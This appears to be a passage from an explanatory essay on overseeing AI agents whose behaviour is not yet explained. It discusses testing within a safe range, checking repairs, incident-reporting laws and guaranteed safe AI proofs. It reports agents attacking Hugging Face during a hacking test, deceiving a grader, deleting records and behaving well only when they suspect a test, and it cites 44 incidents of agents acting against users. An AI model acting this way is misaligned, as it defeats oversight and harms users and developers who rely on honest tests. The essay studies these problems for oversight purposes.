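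Outsiders may also need to be involved earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies have often invited outside testers only when a model was finished and about to go on sale. Testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened long before any such test. Apollo, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants outsiders to have the same access as employees throughout development. It has been taking steps to become such an evaluator itself, and METR would be an obvious candidate to run the investigations it proposes. Both organisations could therefore benefit if these proposals are adopted, though their argument doesn't depend on who does the work.

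So far, all of this has depended on the companies' consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at OpenAI. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. Fortune (2026) also argued for a regulator with such powers. It cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

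### Staying within the tested range

An overseer who restricts an agent has to decide what it may still do. The obvious answer is whatever it did reliably in tests, because learned models can fail outside their training data. The emulator cBottle-1-3, for example, stopped correctly reproducing the winds high above the equator in the first year outside its training data.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this in a self-driving car. The car keeps checking whether the assumptions behind its safety assessment still hold. If the weather or traffic no longer fits them, a simpler backup system takes over, with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about the road.

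Such a boundary is harder to draw around an office agent, because no instrument can measure how unusual a customer's request is in the way a car's sensor can measure rain. Even where quantities can be measured, checking them one at a time may not be enough. Subel and Zanna's ocean emulator understated the seasonal changes of 6,000 years ago because familiar temperatures and salinities occurred in unfamiliar combinations.

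The boundary can also move without any change to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them. A safety record from before the drivers changed their behavior would no longer apply.

### Testing a repair

After a developer changes an agent to stop a behaviour, the tests that guided the change can't show whether it worked. NCAR's team used the ice age to choose its corrections to CESM2, so the ice age could no longer be an independent test of the corrected model.

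Suppose an agent misbehaves in 30% of scenarios of a certain kind, and the developer trains it on 20 of them until it behaves well in all 20. The agent may have improved in general, or it may have learned to handle only those 20. It would get a perfect score on the old scenarios either way, so retesting it on them can't show which happened. On 20 new scenarios, an agent that has improved in general will behave well in all 20, while one that has learned only the old ones has a $0.7^{20}$ chance of doing so, or about 1 in 1,250.

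New scenarios will not expose an agent that has learned to recognise tests in general. Cotra reports that this is a current worry about the scores companies publish on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It is hard to tell whether training has made the models behave better or taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

### Should a developer train the behaviour away at once?

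A developer who finds an agent deleting records can penalise deletions in training until they stop, but this may destroy the evidence. Training changes numbers throughout the network, so unless someone has kept a copy, the agent that deleted the records no longer exists. Tests also become less informative. Suppose the agent misbehaves 10% of the time everywhere, and suspects a test in 90% of test runs but only 10% of real tasks. If training teaches it to behave well only when it suspects a test, its misbehaviour falls from 10% to 1% in tests but only from 10% to 9% in real tasks. The developer sees a tenfold improvement in tests, which no longer show how often the agent misbehaves in real tasks.

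There is a good case for training the behaviour away before anyone has explained it. Customers may already be using the agent, an investigation could take months, and even an imperfect repair reduces the harm in the meantime. If the developer first saves the old version and its training records, investigators lose little. Training the behaviour away seems right if people are at risk, provided the developer does not then treat good results on the old tests as proof that the problem has gone. If only test machines are at risk, there is less reason to hurry.

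Companies can also slow the process that may have caused the trouble. Cotra writes that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

### Must a developer report a surprise in a test?

Two American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations.

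The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
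- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last item excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The amended New York law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses almost the same words. On a plain reading, most unexplained test results fall outside both laws.

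| What happens in the test | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes simulated records for no known reason | No |
| An agent deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | No |
| An agent deceives its developer's monitors in a test of something else | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| An agent deceives a stranger on the internet | Not for the deception alone |

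The exclusion is sensible because testers provoke deception on purpose, and having to report every success would discourage them. But it covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, so it may not cover a real surprise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive a grader that did not exist. A regulator applying the definition would have to decide whether an imaginary grader is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

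Both laws require a developer to report an incident even if it can't yet explain the cause. California allows 15 days from the discovery of the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. In both states, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The required report gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give a cause, and the developer may amend it later.

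A surprise that does not count as an incident could still reach officials through a developer's risk summaries. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that left an alarming test out of a reassuring summary might be breaking the law, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

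Outside scientists will learn little from these incident reports, because both states exempt them from their public-records laws and will instead publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

### Can a proof replace the tests?

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing will never justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. The rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory.

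Their alternative, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. It starts with a world model, which engineers may write by hand or train on data. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. The result has the form

$$\text{if the world behaves as } W \text{ describes, then } P(\text{violation}) \le \delta$$

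where $W$ is the world model and $\delta$ is a small number.

If a real pedestrian surprises us by doing something that $W$ rules out, the "if" in the proof is false, and the proof no longer applies to that street even though every step is correct. It is less harmful for $W$ to include things that no pedestrian ever does, because a car proved safe in $W$ is still safe, though it may brake too often. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to include too many possibilities rather than too few. Model-only behaviour can badly mislead a climate scientist, but here it only makes the proof harder to obtain.

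They have several answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One is that the proof can allow for errors in $W$. If $W$ is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For 1,000 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 gives only 37%. To reach 99%, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.00001. But a surprise is evidence that $\varepsilon$ has been set too low, so the overseer again has to argue about a probability. Tian and colleagues also showed that an agent that plans with a learned model tends to find the model's mistakes, so an $\varepsilon$ measured in ordinary use may be much too low for the plans the agent chooses.

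Another answer is that an AI system could threaten humanity only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be too. But a dangerous agent might not need accurate long predictions, because it could correct its mistakes as it went along. TD-MPC2 could balance a pole despite poor long predictions because it kept observing the pole and replanning. A proof has to account in advance for what will happen, so its predictions can't be corrected along the way.

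Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least written down, so engineers can look for the one that failed when a surprise occurs. How much this helps depends on the kind of model. Engineers could not look up the failed assumption in a trained simulator that nobody can read, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank near the bottom for the safety it could offer, well below a model that experts have fully audited.

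In 2024 this was a research programme, with examples ranging from translating computer code to diagnosing disease. Writing proofs took rare expertise, but Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of that work. Better automated provers make the verifier easier to build, but they can't show that $W$ is right. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests in 2026 suggest that learned world models are still far from good enough. The leading companies were not offering guarantees of this kind. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that they did not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly check, and that there was no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

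The approach looks more promising for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification and the world model for this task can both be simple. An overseer could use a device like that to limit what an unexplained agent can do, without proving anything about the agent.

### Where the comparison with science breaks down

Most of the methods that worked for climate and water assume that the system being studied stays the same from one experiment to the next. That assumption can fail for an AI agent because, unlike CESM2's clouds, its behaviour can depend on whether anyone is checking it. Developers make this dependence more likely whenever they train agents on material that resembles their tests.

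AI models also go out of date much faster than they can be understood. METR published its evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An explanation that took four years, as CESM2's did, would describe a model that almost nobody still used. Frequent replacement also weakens the argument from a good record, since each new model starts without one. But the causes of a behaviour may outlast the model. If one model learned to cheat from impossible tasks in training, its successors could too. Overseers therefore have reason to concentrate on METR's questions about training more than on the details of a single model.

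The most serious difference is that nobody can make the final check, a measurement of the target, for a catastrophe. D'Ancona's fish-market records and the trials with real robots were such measurements. Climate scientists can at least turn to past climates, but for AI the nearest substitute is a record of smaller incidents. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 in May 2026, in which agents from the major companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such cases show how agents can behave, but not how much damage a more capable one could cause.

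A long period without disaster is limited evidence of future safety. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that has driven a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. The usual 95% upper limit is higher, at about three failures per million miles, and it holds only while the car and the roads stay the same. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk from AI even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems will suddenly become much more capable by improving themselves.
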